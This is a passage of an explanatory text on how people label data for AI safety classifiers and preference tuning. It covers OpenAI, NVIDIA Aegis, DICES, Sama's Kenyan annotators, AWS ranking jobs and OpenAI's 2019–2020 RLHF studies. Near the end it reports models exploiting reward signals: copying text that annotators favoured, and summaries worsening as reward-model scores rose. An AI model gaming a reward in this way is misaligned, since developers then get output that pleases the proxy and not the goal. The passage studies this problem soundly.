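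Annotation errors are a bigger problem when harmful messages are rare. If 10 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and annotators recognise 90% of the harmful messages but wrongly mark 1% of the harmless ones, they will produce nine correct "unsafe" labels and about 100 incorrect ones. A classifier would learn what "unsafe" means from a set of examples in which about 92% are harmless.

Some real categories are even rarer. In a sample of prompts from OpenAI's users, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, which is about four and two messages in 10,000. OpenAI therefore used active learning, in three stages:

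1. Draw a large random sample of user traffic, mask personal information and score every message with the current classifier.
2. Select messages by three methods at once. Take some at random, some that score above a threshold for a harmful category, and some that score close to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
3. Combine the selected messages, weighting them to keep the mixture varied, and send them to annotators. Retrain the classifier on the new labels and start again.

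This process, unlike Ground Truth's automated labelling, adds random messages in every round, so annotators can catch harmful content that the classifier labels safe with high confidence.

This method needs an initial classifier. OpenAI had little public data on self-harm and graphic violence, so it used its language model GPT-3 to write examples from templates. One template was a prompt for a forum post about a friend's self-harm that avoided the word "self-harm". These examples helped train both the initial classifier and the annotators.

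Markov and colleagues compared active learning with random sampling over three rounds. Both methods started from the same 6,000 labelled examples, and in each round they selected about 2,000 messages from 500,000. About 40% of the messages chosen by active learning had at least one harmful label, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random.

| Category | Random sampling | Active learning | Ratio |
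|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |

The ratio for hateful threats is uncertain. If the percentages cover all three rounds, random sampling found only about two such messages. Active learning still has a clear advantage, because it found at least ten times as many harmful messages as random sampling in all eight categories the classifier predicts. At a ratio of 20, the 10,000 annotations in the example above would yield 200 harmful messages instead of ten.

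Public datasets were a poor substitute for real traffic. Markov and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a classifier that finds every harmful item with no false alarms. Trained on about 90,000 public examples, their classifier scored 0.063 for self-harm on OpenAI's traffic. Another 69,000 synthetic examples raised this to 0.086, and 60,000 labelled messages from real traffic raised it to 0.621.

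Using real traffic means showing users' messages to annotators. Markov and colleagues say that OpenAI obtained consent from the customers whose data it used and let them opt out. Law360 reports in *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in 2026, alleging that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

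### Checking labels when most items are safe

OpenAI's researchers held regular sessions to discuss ambiguous items and items that outside annotators and internal auditors had labelled differently. They then added clearer definitions and more examples to the guidelines. They don't report how many annotators saw each item or how often the annotators agreed, so readers can't compare the labels' consistency with that of other projects.

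They do explain how they audited the work. Because overall accuracy can hide failure on a rare category, auditors took each category separately and checked ten randomly chosen items that annotators had labelled as harmful and ten that the classifier considered more likely harmful than not. They then calculated an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

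Precision is the share of items marked harmful that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that were marked. Suppose annotators marked 12 of the 20 items as harmful, and the auditor agrees on nine of those 12 but finds three harmful items they missed. Precision and recall are then both 9/12, and F1 is 0.75. Twenty items is a small sample, and it can't reveal harmful messages that both the annotators and the classifier missed.

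To find mistakes already in the dataset, the researchers split it in half, trained a classifier on each half and used it to score the other. They audited some of the items where the classifier disagreed with the label. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the disputed items.

A classifier can learn the wrong rule from correctly labelled data. In one public dataset, 17 of the 21 examples containing "all immigrants" were hateful, which may be why OpenAI's classifier treated the phrase as hateful. An early version also flagged "black women". OpenAI added synthetic sentences that applied the same insults to groups of people and to objects such as a "black blanket", so that neither the insult nor the group alone predicted the label. The classifier's score for detecting hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

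The finished classifier did better than Google's Perspective API on OpenAI's own test set, scoring 0.80 against 0.69 for hateful content and 0.74 against 0.52 for violence. Perspective did better on four of the five categories in Jigsaw, a set of toxic comments whose categories differ from OpenAI's. Markov and colleagues conclude that training and test data need matching categories. A developer whose policy differs from OpenAI's should therefore not expect the same results.

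### How NVIDIA labelled Aegis 2.0

NVIDIA avoided the problem of rare items by starting from collections that already contained many harmful prompts. These included Anthropic's human preference data and a collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. NVIDIA generated responses with Mistral-7B, an older model that complied with many harmful requests. This produced too few refusals, so NVIDIA used Gemma-2-27B to write 5,200 more.

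About 12 annotators, all living in the United States, worked on the project over six months. Eight had a background in creative writing and four in engineering. They worked independently, and NVIDIA says each item received at least three annotations. But the reported total is 86,736 annotations for 29,048 items, an average of slightly less than three, so some items must have had fewer.

Several times a week, project leads re-evaluated at least 15% of completed items and sent annotators corrections with short explanations. Annotators also had at least a full working day between batches to correct their own answers. A majority vote settled the remaining disagreements.

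Agreement was about 74%. Ghosh and colleagues don't specify whether this figure is for exact categories or only broader labels, or whether they measured it before the corrections. Given each label's share of the dataset, kappa would be about 0.56 if the figure covers "safe", "unsafe" and "Needs Caution", or about 0.48 if it covers only "safe" and "unsafe". Both values would indicate moderate agreement.

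Before the vote, the researchers merged all the harmful categories into "unsafe". If three annotators answer "violence", "threat" and "safe", the label is "unsafe", although no two chose the same category. The vote produced 15,012 unsafe items, 10,196 safe ones and 3,840 marked "Needs Caution".

NVIDIA counted "Needs Caution" as safe when it trained its classifiers, so 52% of these items were labelled unsafe. A stricter developer could count it as unsafe, which would raise the figure to 65% without new annotations. NVIDIA suggests that a gaming chatbot might tolerate more dark humour than a product for businesses.

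### Labels from people and labels from models

The annotators judged each conversation as a whole, because NVIDIA thought separate judgements of the prompt and response would be too cumbersome. This created a problem for refusals. One prompt in the dataset asks how to ship a bomb without getting caught. The conversation is unsafe even if the chatbot refuses to help, but the refusal itself is safe. NVIDIA therefore used models to supply many of the response labels:

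| Items | Number | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts alone | 16,880 | People |
| Prompts with Mistral responses | 12,168 | People for the prompt. The response is safe if people judged the conversation safe; otherwise, three models vote |
| Prompts with Gemma refusals | 5,200 | No human annotation; every refusal counts as safe |

The prompt gets the same label as the conversation. If a harmless question receives a harmful answer, the question is also labelled "unsafe", and the classifier may learn to block it. NVIDIA reasons that a prompt that can draw out a harmful response is itself a risk. This makes sense for jailbreaks, but less so for ordinary questions to a model prone to harmful answers.

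NVIDIA chose the three models by comparing their answers on 2,000 items with those of WildGuard, an existing safety classifier. The labels for responses in unsafe conversations therefore depend on how well the models match WildGuard, and NVIDIA reports no check against human judgements of the same responses.

When NVIDIA gave every response the label of its whole conversation instead of using model labels, its classifier's F1 on responses fell from 0.753 to 0.511 on one outside test and from 0.789 to 0.521 on another. NVIDIA never asked people to label the responses separately, so the result doesn't show that models label responses better than people.

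The following table compares AegisGuard, NVIDIA's fine-tuned version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with other classifiers. The last column is an average over four outside tests.

| Classifier | F1 on Aegis prompts | F1 on Aegis responses | Average F1 on outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AegisGuard | 0.868 | 0.866 | 0.808 |
| WildGuard | 0.819 | 0.835 | 0.828 |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.773 | 0.657 | 0.764 |
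| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.378 | 0.474 | 0.385 |

AegisGuard's lead on its own test set is weak evidence of general quality, since it learned from the same category scheme and the same sources of labels. WildGuard has a similar advantage on three of the four outside tests, which match its training data. Llama Guard 3 is a more informative comparison, because it started from the same family of models as AegisGuard and none of the tests were its own. Annotators' free-text descriptions also seem to have helped, since including the nine additional categories raised the average F1 from 0.787 to 0.803.

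None of these scores predict how often a filter would block harmless messages in ordinary use. On a test where half the items are unsafe, an F1 of about 0.87 could mean that a classifier catches 87% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 13% of harmless ones. If only 10 of every 10,000 messages were harmful, the same classifier would flag about nine harmful messages and 1,300 harmless ones. Everyday messages are easier to recognise as safe than those in Aegis, so the real number of false alarms should be lower, but only a test on real traffic could show by how much.

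### Newer datasets

*Paved with True Intents* (2026) introduces AIMS, a human-labelled dataset that records what users intend. Its makers took English prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset used to develop WildGuard, and kept those that a group of classifiers rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. Of these prompts, 70.1% were adversarial. AIMS should therefore be useful for training a classifier on difficult cases, but it can't show how common they are.

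*TWGuard* (2026), a project on safety filters for Taiwan, shows that harmful items can remain rare even after screening. Automated screening reduced 21,012 prompts to 930, and annotators found only 48 of those harmful. Screening worked better on posts from a Taiwanese forum, where 621 of 2,009 selected posts were harmful. The researchers discarded about a fifth of the selected posts because annotators were unsure or the posts fell outside the criteria.

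Other recent projects rely more heavily on models. *DT-Guard* (2026) used the language model GLM-5.1 to annotate data from a pool of 1.9 million items and compared its answers with the original labels, using repeated votes and expert checks. The final dataset has about 450,000 prompts and 361,000 responses, far more than the Aegis team could have labelled. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), a trained annotator and a group of six models each sorted 2,123 conversations into nine categories, with a kappa of 0.59 between the annotator and the group. With only one human annotator, it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement would also occur between two people.

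### How much safety judgements vary

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied disagreement between annotators by collecting far more annotations per conversation than usual. In these conversations, people had tried to provoke a Google chatbot into unsafe answers. For one set, 123 annotators in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for a balance of age and ethnic groups, and later excluded 19 annotators for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast. A second set had 990 conversations with 60 to 70 annotations each, from annotators in the United States and India.

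*SimBench* (2025) reprints an item from the second set. After the user confirms they are fine, the chatbot says, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." One annotator might find this considerate, while another might worry that it pushes away someone who needs support.

Annotators answered 16 questions about each of the 350 conversations, covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations. A single "yes" made their overall judgement "unsafe". This rule is sensitive to mistakes. Someone who wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of questions would call 15% of completely safe conversations unsafe. Of the 36,400 overall judgements from the 104 remaining annotators, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

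Google's safety experts also labelled these conversations, and the crowd's majority disagreed with them on 34%. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened in 4%. The experts write Google's annotation guidelines, so part of the gap may come from their better knowledge of the rules rather than from different values.

Differences between demographic groups are harder to interpret. Latine annotators agreed with one another most by one measure, and White annotators by two others. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere differences of opinion from careless answers or badly designed questions.

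These results are a reason for caution about using three annotators per item. If 40% of people consider a conversation unsafe, a random group of three will produce an "unsafe" majority 35% of the time, so the label depends largely on which annotators see the item.

### Why a filter still needs one policy

A filter must either block a message or let it through, and users can reasonably expect it to treat similar messages alike. Developers can therefore argue that annotators should judge whether a text breaks a written policy, not whether they personally find it unsafe. OpenAI took this approach. Markov and colleagues found that vague instructions left annotators to rely on their own judgement, and that the inconsistent labels interfered with the classifier's training.

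This is a good argument for clear guidelines, but it doesn't settle what the policy should be or whose views should shape it. Markov and colleagues warn that a majority vote can erase the views of marginalised groups, including on content about those groups. They also cite research in which classifiers trained on individual annotations did at least as well as those trained on combined labels, and gave better information about uncertainty.

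A developer can keep these differences in the data and still apply one policy. For example, a classifier could predict what share of annotators would call a message unsafe, and a filter could block any message scoring above 30%. A homework assistant for children might use a lower threshold than a tool for novelists.

### Sama's work for OpenAI

Annotators have to read the harmful text however a developer writes its policy. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with staff in Kenya. Perrigo (2023) investigated the project for TIME in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using internal documents, payslips and interviews with four Sama employees. About three dozen annotators in three teams labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI confirmed that their work contributed to a detection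 tool later built into ChatGPT.

Sama disputed several of the employees' claims:

| | According to employees and documents | According to Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two employees had access only to group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |

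At the time, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checks and team leaders.

All four employees said the work had left them mentally scarred, and one described recurring visions after reading a graphic passage. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It also said it had understood that annotators could refuse work without penalty. Richard Mathenge, who also worked on the project, later spoke to TIME under his own name.

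In one borderline case in the documents, an annotator asked OpenAI whether a sexually explicit story counted as sexual violence, since it began with a rape but later became ambiguous about consent. The file contains no answer. Markov and colleagues held regular sessions for this kind of question, but they don't name their vendors, so it is unclear whether Sama's labels trained their classifier.

Sama ended the work in early 2022, eight months earlier than planned. It said OpenAI had asked for illegal images in a separate pilot project. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Employees said managers had told them the reason was TIME's critical report on Sama's work for Facebook. Most annotators moved to lower-paid projects without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs.

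Some later projects reportedly protected annotators better. Annotators on NVIDIA's Aegis project volunteered for the work and had regular individual meetings with project leads. Annotators for *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) received extra pay for safety work and could skip any item they found distressing. Both accounts come from the researchers rather than the annotators.

In January 2023, Sama announced that it would stop all text annotation and content moderation. It is now closing altogether. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in November that the company had told creditors it was liquidating its assets.

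## Ranking model responses on Ground Truth

Preference tuning needs judgements about several responses to the same prompt, which classification jobs don't collect. AWS (2023) announced support for collecting these judgements in Ground Truth Plus, a managed service that supplies both the annotators and the software. AWS's *High-quality human feedback for your generative AI applications* gives an example in which an annotator ranks three responses from clearest to least clear. In June 2025, AWS introduced the Text Ranking template, which lets customers set up ranking jobs themselves.

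### The Text Ranking template

The manifest for a ranking job holds the prompt under "source" and a list of responses under "responses", according to AWS's *Power Your LLM Training and Evaluation*. Suppose a bank without branches wants to improve its chatbot. One item, spread over several lines, might be:

```json
{"source": "Where is your nearest branch?",
 "responses": [
   "We don't have any branches.",
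   "We don't have branches, but you can open an account or apply for a loan in our app, and our support team is there day and night.",
   "A branch? What century is this?",
   "We're a digital-only bank, so you can do everything online or in our app."]}
```

The bank writes the instructions and names one or more ranking dimensions, and annotators rank responses A, B, C and D separately on each dimension. AWS's example uses helpfulness and clarity. The guidelines still have to define these terms, for instance by explaining whether mentioning loans and support makes B more helpful than D.

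A checkbox allows ties. If the bank leaves it off, annotators have to put one response first even when they see no difference.

When the job finishes, the output manifest points to a file that holds each annotator's ranking separately. In the code from AWS's *Align Meta Llama 3 to human preferences with DPO*, a ranking is a list of ranks in the original order of the responses. If an annotator prefers B, then D, then A, then C, the list is 3, 1, 4, 2, because A came third, B first, C fourth and D second.

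This format is easy to misread. A developer who read 3, 1, 4, 2 as "the third response is best, then the first" would get C, A, D, B, the reverse of the annotator's ranking. AWS describes the output as "re-ranked indices", which could fit either reading. Checking a few items by hand would reveal the mistake.

### From a ranking to pairs

DPO, the training method introduced earlier, learns from pairs of responses. A ranking of $n$ responses contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so ranking four responses gives six pairs. The ranking B, D, A, C means that B beats D, A and C, that D beats A and C, and that A beats C.

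Each pair becomes one record in the format that AWS's *DPO* specifies. The record for D and C is:

```json
{"prompt": "Where is your nearest branch?",
 "chosen": "We're a digital-only bank, so you can do everything online or in our app.",
 "rejected": "A branch? What century is this?"}
```

If the annotator ties D and A, only five records remain, because the format can't represent a tie. If three responses tied for first, only three records would remain, all with C as the rejected response. A tie suggests that the model should value the responses about equally, but that information doesn't reach training.

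### When annotators rank differently

Ground Truth combines annotations automatically in its built-in classification jobs, but not in ranking jobs. AWS's *Annotation consolidation* (2026) lists consolidation functions for five kinds of task, and ranking is not among them. Customers can combine the rankings after the job or write a function that Ground Truth calls to combine them. According to AWS's *Using pre-annotation and post-annotation Lambda functions*, Ground Truth calls the function when every annotator has answered or when the task expires, whichever comes first. The function therefore has to handle items with fewer rankings than the customer requested.

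Suppose that a second annotator ranks the bank's responses B, A, D, C, swapping the two in the middle:

| Pair | First annotator prefers | Second annotator prefers | DPO record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | B | B chosen, A rejected |
| A and C | A | A | A chosen, C rejected |
| A and D | D | A | Disputed |
| B and C | B | B | B chosen, C rejected |
| B and D | B | B | B chosen, D rejected |
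| C and D | D | D | D chosen, C rejected |

The annotators agree on five of six pairs, or 83%. Two people ranking at random would agree on half the pairs on average, so the kappa formula gives (0.833 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.67. For rankings without ties, this equals Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how similar two rankings are.

The simplest way to handle the dispute is to drop the pair and export five records. This loses little if the two responses are about equally good. Across a whole dataset, though, dropping disputed pairs removes the close decisions, so the model learns mostly from easy ones.

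A vote needs a third annotator. The bank could ask that person to rank all four responses, or reduce the reading by sending only A and D in a second job. Votes on full rankings can also contradict each other. If three annotators rank the top three responses as B > D > A, D > A > B, and A > B > D, two of them prefer B to D, two prefer D to A, and two prefer A to B. No single ranking fits all three results. DPO can still train on these three preferences, but they form a cycle, so the scores that fit them best are equal for all three responses.

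The third choice is a fractional label, which records the share of annotators who preferred D. Let $q$ be that share and let $m$ be the quantity inside the sigmoid in the DPO loss, which is positive when training has moved the model towards D more than towards A. The loss becomes

$$L = -\,q \log \sigma(m) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-m)$$

and it is lowest when $\sigma(m) = q$. With one annotator on each side, $q$ is 0.5 and training pushes $m$ towards zero. If two of three annotators prefer D, the best value of $m$ is 0.69. A majority vote would instead give an ordinary record, whose loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, so the model could become far more confident than the annotators were.

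AWS's DPO format has no field for a fraction, but the bank can export each annotator's pairs separately. The two rankings then give 12 records, in which each agreed pair appears twice and the disputed pair appears once in each direction. The average loss is the same as with fractional labels. However, including the disputed pair conflicts with AWS's advice that the chosen and rejected responses should "differ meaningfully in quality".

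For a large job, exporting everything is a reasonable default if the annotators are careful, because it keeps the real amount of disagreement in the data. If some are careless, the bank needs to find them first. It could treat every pair as a classification item with two categories, "first response better" and "second response better", and apply the Dawid-Skene method. The method's confusion matrices would also show which annotators tend to favour the first response.

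### When dimensions conflict

Suppose one annotator ranks the responses B, D, A, C for helpfulness but A, D, B, C for clarity, because A, the shortest factual answer, is the clearest. A DPO record needs one winner, so the bank has to combine the two rankings.

Averaging the ranks doesn't help here:

| Response | Helpfulness rank | Clarity rank | Equal weights | Helpfulness counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
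| A | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.33 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.67 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.00 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.00 |

With equal weights, A, B and D tie, and the ranking shows only that C is worse than the other three. Doubling the weight on helpfulness gives the order B, D, A, C again, while doubling the weight on clarity gives A, D, B, C. The bank's choice of weights therefore determines which response the model learns to prefer, even though no annotator was asked about the trade-off.

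The bank could export only the pairs on which both dimensions agree. That leaves A, B and D each beating C, the same three records that equal weights produce. The bank could instead rank by helpfulness and use clarity only to break ties, which makes sense if a clear but unhelpful answer has little value to customers.

These rules all treat the step from first to second place as equal to the step from third to fourth, because a ranking doesn't record preference strength. Here B may be only slightly more helpful than D, while C is useless. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) notes that people find it difficult to score strength reliably, and proposes asking which of two preferences is stronger. An annotator might judge whether "D over C" is a clearer case than "B over D". In tests on the public dataset UltraFeedback, DPO with this extra signal outperformed both ordinary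 DPO and DPO with margins taken from the dataset's own scores. The method requires additional annotations, and the Text Ranking template has no question of this kind.

A customer who needs only one ranking can avoid the problem by asking annotators for an overall judgement. The annotators then decide how to weigh helpfulness against clarity, and they may not all weigh them the same way.

### How many responses to rank

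More responses per prompt give many more pairs for the same amount of reading. Suppose the bank can pay annotators to read 1,200 responses:

| Responses per prompt | Prompts covered | Pairs per prompt | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| 3 | 400 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 300 | 6 | 1,800 |
| 6 | 200 | 15 | 3,000 |

The last column overstates the gain. Once an annotator has put B above D, D above A, and A above C, the other three pairs follow. Four responses can be ordered in 24 ways, so a ranking holds at most as much information as 4.6 independent yes-or-no answers, not six. One mistake can also affect several pairs. If an annotator misreads C as a good answer and moves it from last place to first, three pairs are wrong. Developers have to account for this correlation when they group pairs for training.

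The table also leaves out the effort of comparing responses. An annotator ranking six responses has to remember all six or keep rereading them. Covering 200 prompts instead of 600 also means the model is trained on fewer of the questions customers ask. HumanSignal's *Human Preferences collection for RLHF*, a guide from the company behind the labelling tool Label Studio, recommends two responses per prompt to keep the task simple.

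*Ranking / Drag-and-Drop*, from the documentation for Potato, another annotation tool, suggests that annotators who get tired of ranking six or more items choose only the best and the worst. They still have to read every item, but they don't have to order the ones in between. With four responses, these two choices determine the preference in five of the six pairs. In the bank's example, picking B as best and C as worst leaves only A and D to compare, the pair on which the two annotators disagreed. With six responses, the same two choices determine the preference in nine of 15 pairs.

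Ranking three or four responses seems sensible for short answers like the bank's, but two may be better for long answers, where reading takes most of the time and details are easy to forget.

### AWS's Llama 3 example

AWS's Llama 3 post describes a complete ranking job for a fictional digital bank, Example Bank. AWS wanted Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model, to answer customers in line with the bank's values, such as transparency and security. It combined common call-centre questions with toxic and off-topic ones and sent each to the model four times. All four responses came from the model that AWS was about to train, as Lambert recommends. In the prompt, AWS described the bank and asked for one or two sentences. It also included the line "Sometimes you are smart with your answers", which may have encouraged flippant replies.

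Annotators from a private workforce ranked the four responses on a single dimension, "BrandValue". They followed a one-sentence instruction to rank the responses by alignment with the organisation's brand. Only one annotator ranked each item, so AWS had no disagreements to resolve and could not measure how consistently different annotators would rank the same responses.

AWS's code keeps only the responses ranked first and fourth. For the ranking B, D, A, C, it would export B as preferred to C and discard the other five pairs. This fits AWS's advice about meaningful differences in quality, and swapping the two middle responses would not change the record. But the annotator has to read four responses to produce one record, and the model isn't trained to tell a good answer from a slightly better one. Asking annotators for only the best and worst responses would produce the same data with less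 work.

The code also doesn't handle all ties, although the template allows them. If an annotator places two responses joint third, no response has rank four, and the function stops with an error. If two responses share first place, it picks whichever appears earlier in the list.

AWS used 80% of the records for training and 20% for testing, with β set to 0.1. It then compared answers from before and after training in a table, but did not report the number of questions or how often people preferred the new answers. The table labels the earlier answers "Rejected Model Response". If these are the lowest-ranked of the four original responses, as the label suggests, the comparison favours the trained model, because a typical answer from the original model would have been better. The example shows how to connect the steps, but does not provide evidence that the model improved.

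*Improving your LLMs with RLHF on Amazon SageMaker* describes an older AWS experiment that did count preferences. AWS trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning, using a reward model based on Anthropic's public preference data. Annotators then compared the model's responses before and after this training on 100 prompts. They preferred the later response for 30 prompts and the earlier one for 16, and called the other 54 ties.

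AWS summarises this as the new model being at least as good on 84 prompts. Counted the same way, the old model was at least as good on 70. Excluding ties, the new model won 30 of 46 comparisons. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 5% of the time, so this is moderate evidence of a small improvement. AWS also printed sample answers to show that the new model was more factually correct, but one of the new model's answers calls the English explorer Martin Frobisher Spanish.

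Example Bank could run the same kind of count with the Text Ranking template. Each item would pair a response from the original model with one from the trained model, both answering a question that was not in the training data. The two responses would appear in random order, and labellers could rank them as tied.

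## OpenAI's comparison data, 2019 to 2022

AWS's ranking template resembles the method that OpenAI used in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI developed that method over three projects. In 2019, its researchers bought annotations from an outside company, and the resulting model mostly copied text. In 2020, they worked much more closely with annotators on a single task, summarising Reddit posts. For InstructGPT, they kept the close supervision and extended the work to almost anything a customer might type.

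### 2019: four-way choices from Scale AI

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. In two, the model continued a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid physical detail. In the other two, it summarised news articles or Reddit posts.

Each item showed one text and four responses, and the annotator chose the best. Showing four responses instead of two made better use of the time annotators spent reading the text. The researchers had first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but good annotators often used the scale differently from one another, and their standards shifted as the model changed.

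The reward model's loss extends the Bradley-Terry formula to four responses:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\,r(x,\,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{\,r(x,\,y_i)}}$$

where $y_b$ is the response the annotator chose. If all four scores are equal, the predicted probability of the chosen response is 25% and the loss is 1.39. If the chosen response scores one point above the other three, the probability rises to 48% and the loss falls to 0.74. The annotation contains no information about the order of the three losing responses.

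Scale AI, a data-labelling company, supplied the annotators. The researchers sent it brief guidelines and about 100 examples they had labelled themselves. Scale taught the task to a few trusted annotators, then took items on which several of them agreed and used these as gold items for a larger pool of freelancers. The gold items contained responses from the original model, so they became easier to tell apart from ordinary items as training changed the model's writing.

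For the summaries, the researchers collected most annotations while the model was training, so that annotators always judged its recent output. This left little time to check their work, and by the time Scale identified a careless annotator, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's answers.

To measure agreement, two researchers each labelled 100 items that five annotators had already answered:

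| Who is compared | Positive sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two annotators | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and an annotator | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text puts agreement between researchers and annotators at 38% and 46%. The appendix is probably right, because it lists every pairing with a margin of error. In both versions, annotators matched the researchers much less often than the researchers matched each other.

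The labels were still good enough for the two continuation tasks. After training on 5,000 choices, the model beat the original GPT-2 on 88% of passages for sentiment and 86% for description, by majority vote of three annotators.

### Copied summaries and a sign error

After about 60,000 annotations, the summarization model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summary on 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

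This is partly because the researchers' instructions to annotators were to mark down summaries containing information that wasn't in the text, with no mention of copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers found no unsupported statements in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from this model, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries.

Annotators rejected the human-written summaries even though the researchers considered them accurate and better at conveying the overall message. In a post about the project, OpenAI attributed this to speed, because annotators could work very quickly by selecting whichever summary copied the text. Gold items would not have exposed this habit if the trusted annotators who supplied the answers shared it.

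In the sentiment task, a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the responses that the reward model scored lowest. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the mistake also reversed the sign of the drift penalty, and the two reversals together kept the text fluent. Because the guidelines had told annotators to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, the model soon wrote only explicit text, regardless of the opening passage.

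The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving every annotator a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to halt production. The accident also shows that a single sign error can train a model to produce the worst responses, because preference data identifies those as well as the best.

### 2020: working directly with annotators

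In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to Reddit posts with larger models. They collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, which gave them time to check the work. They also dealt with annotators directly instead of leaving quality control to a vendor.

They recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. Annotators earned an hourly wage however many comparisons they finished, which reduced the incentive to rush, although they still had to meet a minimum speed. The workflow had four steps:

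1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few annotators before writing the guidelines.
2. New annotators completed paid training on a shared set of items. On some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who agreed with the researchers often enough could stay.
3. For each item, the annotator first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, without seeing the post. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss once the reader knows the story. The annotator then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.
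4. About 10% to 20% of each annotator's items came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show people where they differed. They also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest annotators.

The guidelines listed six qualities in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. They gave no fixed rule for trading one against another.

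One post shows why it is difficult to choose the better summary. A bride-to-be whose mother left when she was 14 worries that she will cry while trying on wedding dresses and offend her future mother-in-law. She also has problems with her bridal party. Summary A mentions both the dresses and the bridal party but wrongly says that she doubts whether to try on dresses. Summary B is accurate but covers only the fear of crying and causing offence. Four annotators chose A and three chose B.

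To detect gradual changes in annotators' standards, OpenAI included in most batches comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from the same baseline model. The share of annotators who preferred the human-written summaries stayed roughly constant.

### Did closer supervision improve the labels?

Researchers and annotators agreed on about 73% of the training comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. On one set of comparisons that many researchers had labelled, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73%. The margins of error overlap, so annotators agreed with researchers roughly as often as researchers agreed with each other.

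Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it can be used to compare these results with those for the 2019 summaries. Kappa between two researchers was 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020, so the task seems to have been about equally hard in both years. Kappa between researchers and annotators rose from 0.17 to 0.46. The comparison is rough because annotators chose among four summaries in 2019 and two in 2020, and the 2020 figures leave out ties. Still, the rise is good evidence that training and feedback brought annotators closer to the researchers' standard.

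Researchers who discussed their comparisons with one another agreed about 95% of the time, but this doesn't show that their standard was right. Discussion can produce agreement by correcting oversights or by persuading people to adopt a shared rule. Stiennon and colleagues warned that researchers' judgements would be a poor gold standard for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do.

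The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons. Summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human-written summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model won about 70% of the time, or about 65% after adjusting for its longer summaries.

The researchers could not afford to test whether annotators' time would have been better spent writing good summaries for a model to imitate. The experiment therefore shows that the whole process worked, but not that comparisons were the most efficient use of thousands of hours of labour.

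When annotators made small edits that improved a summary but shortened it, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Moderate training against an earlier reward model improved the summaries, but heavy training made them worse, even though their predicted scores kept rising.

### 2022: rankings for InstructGPT

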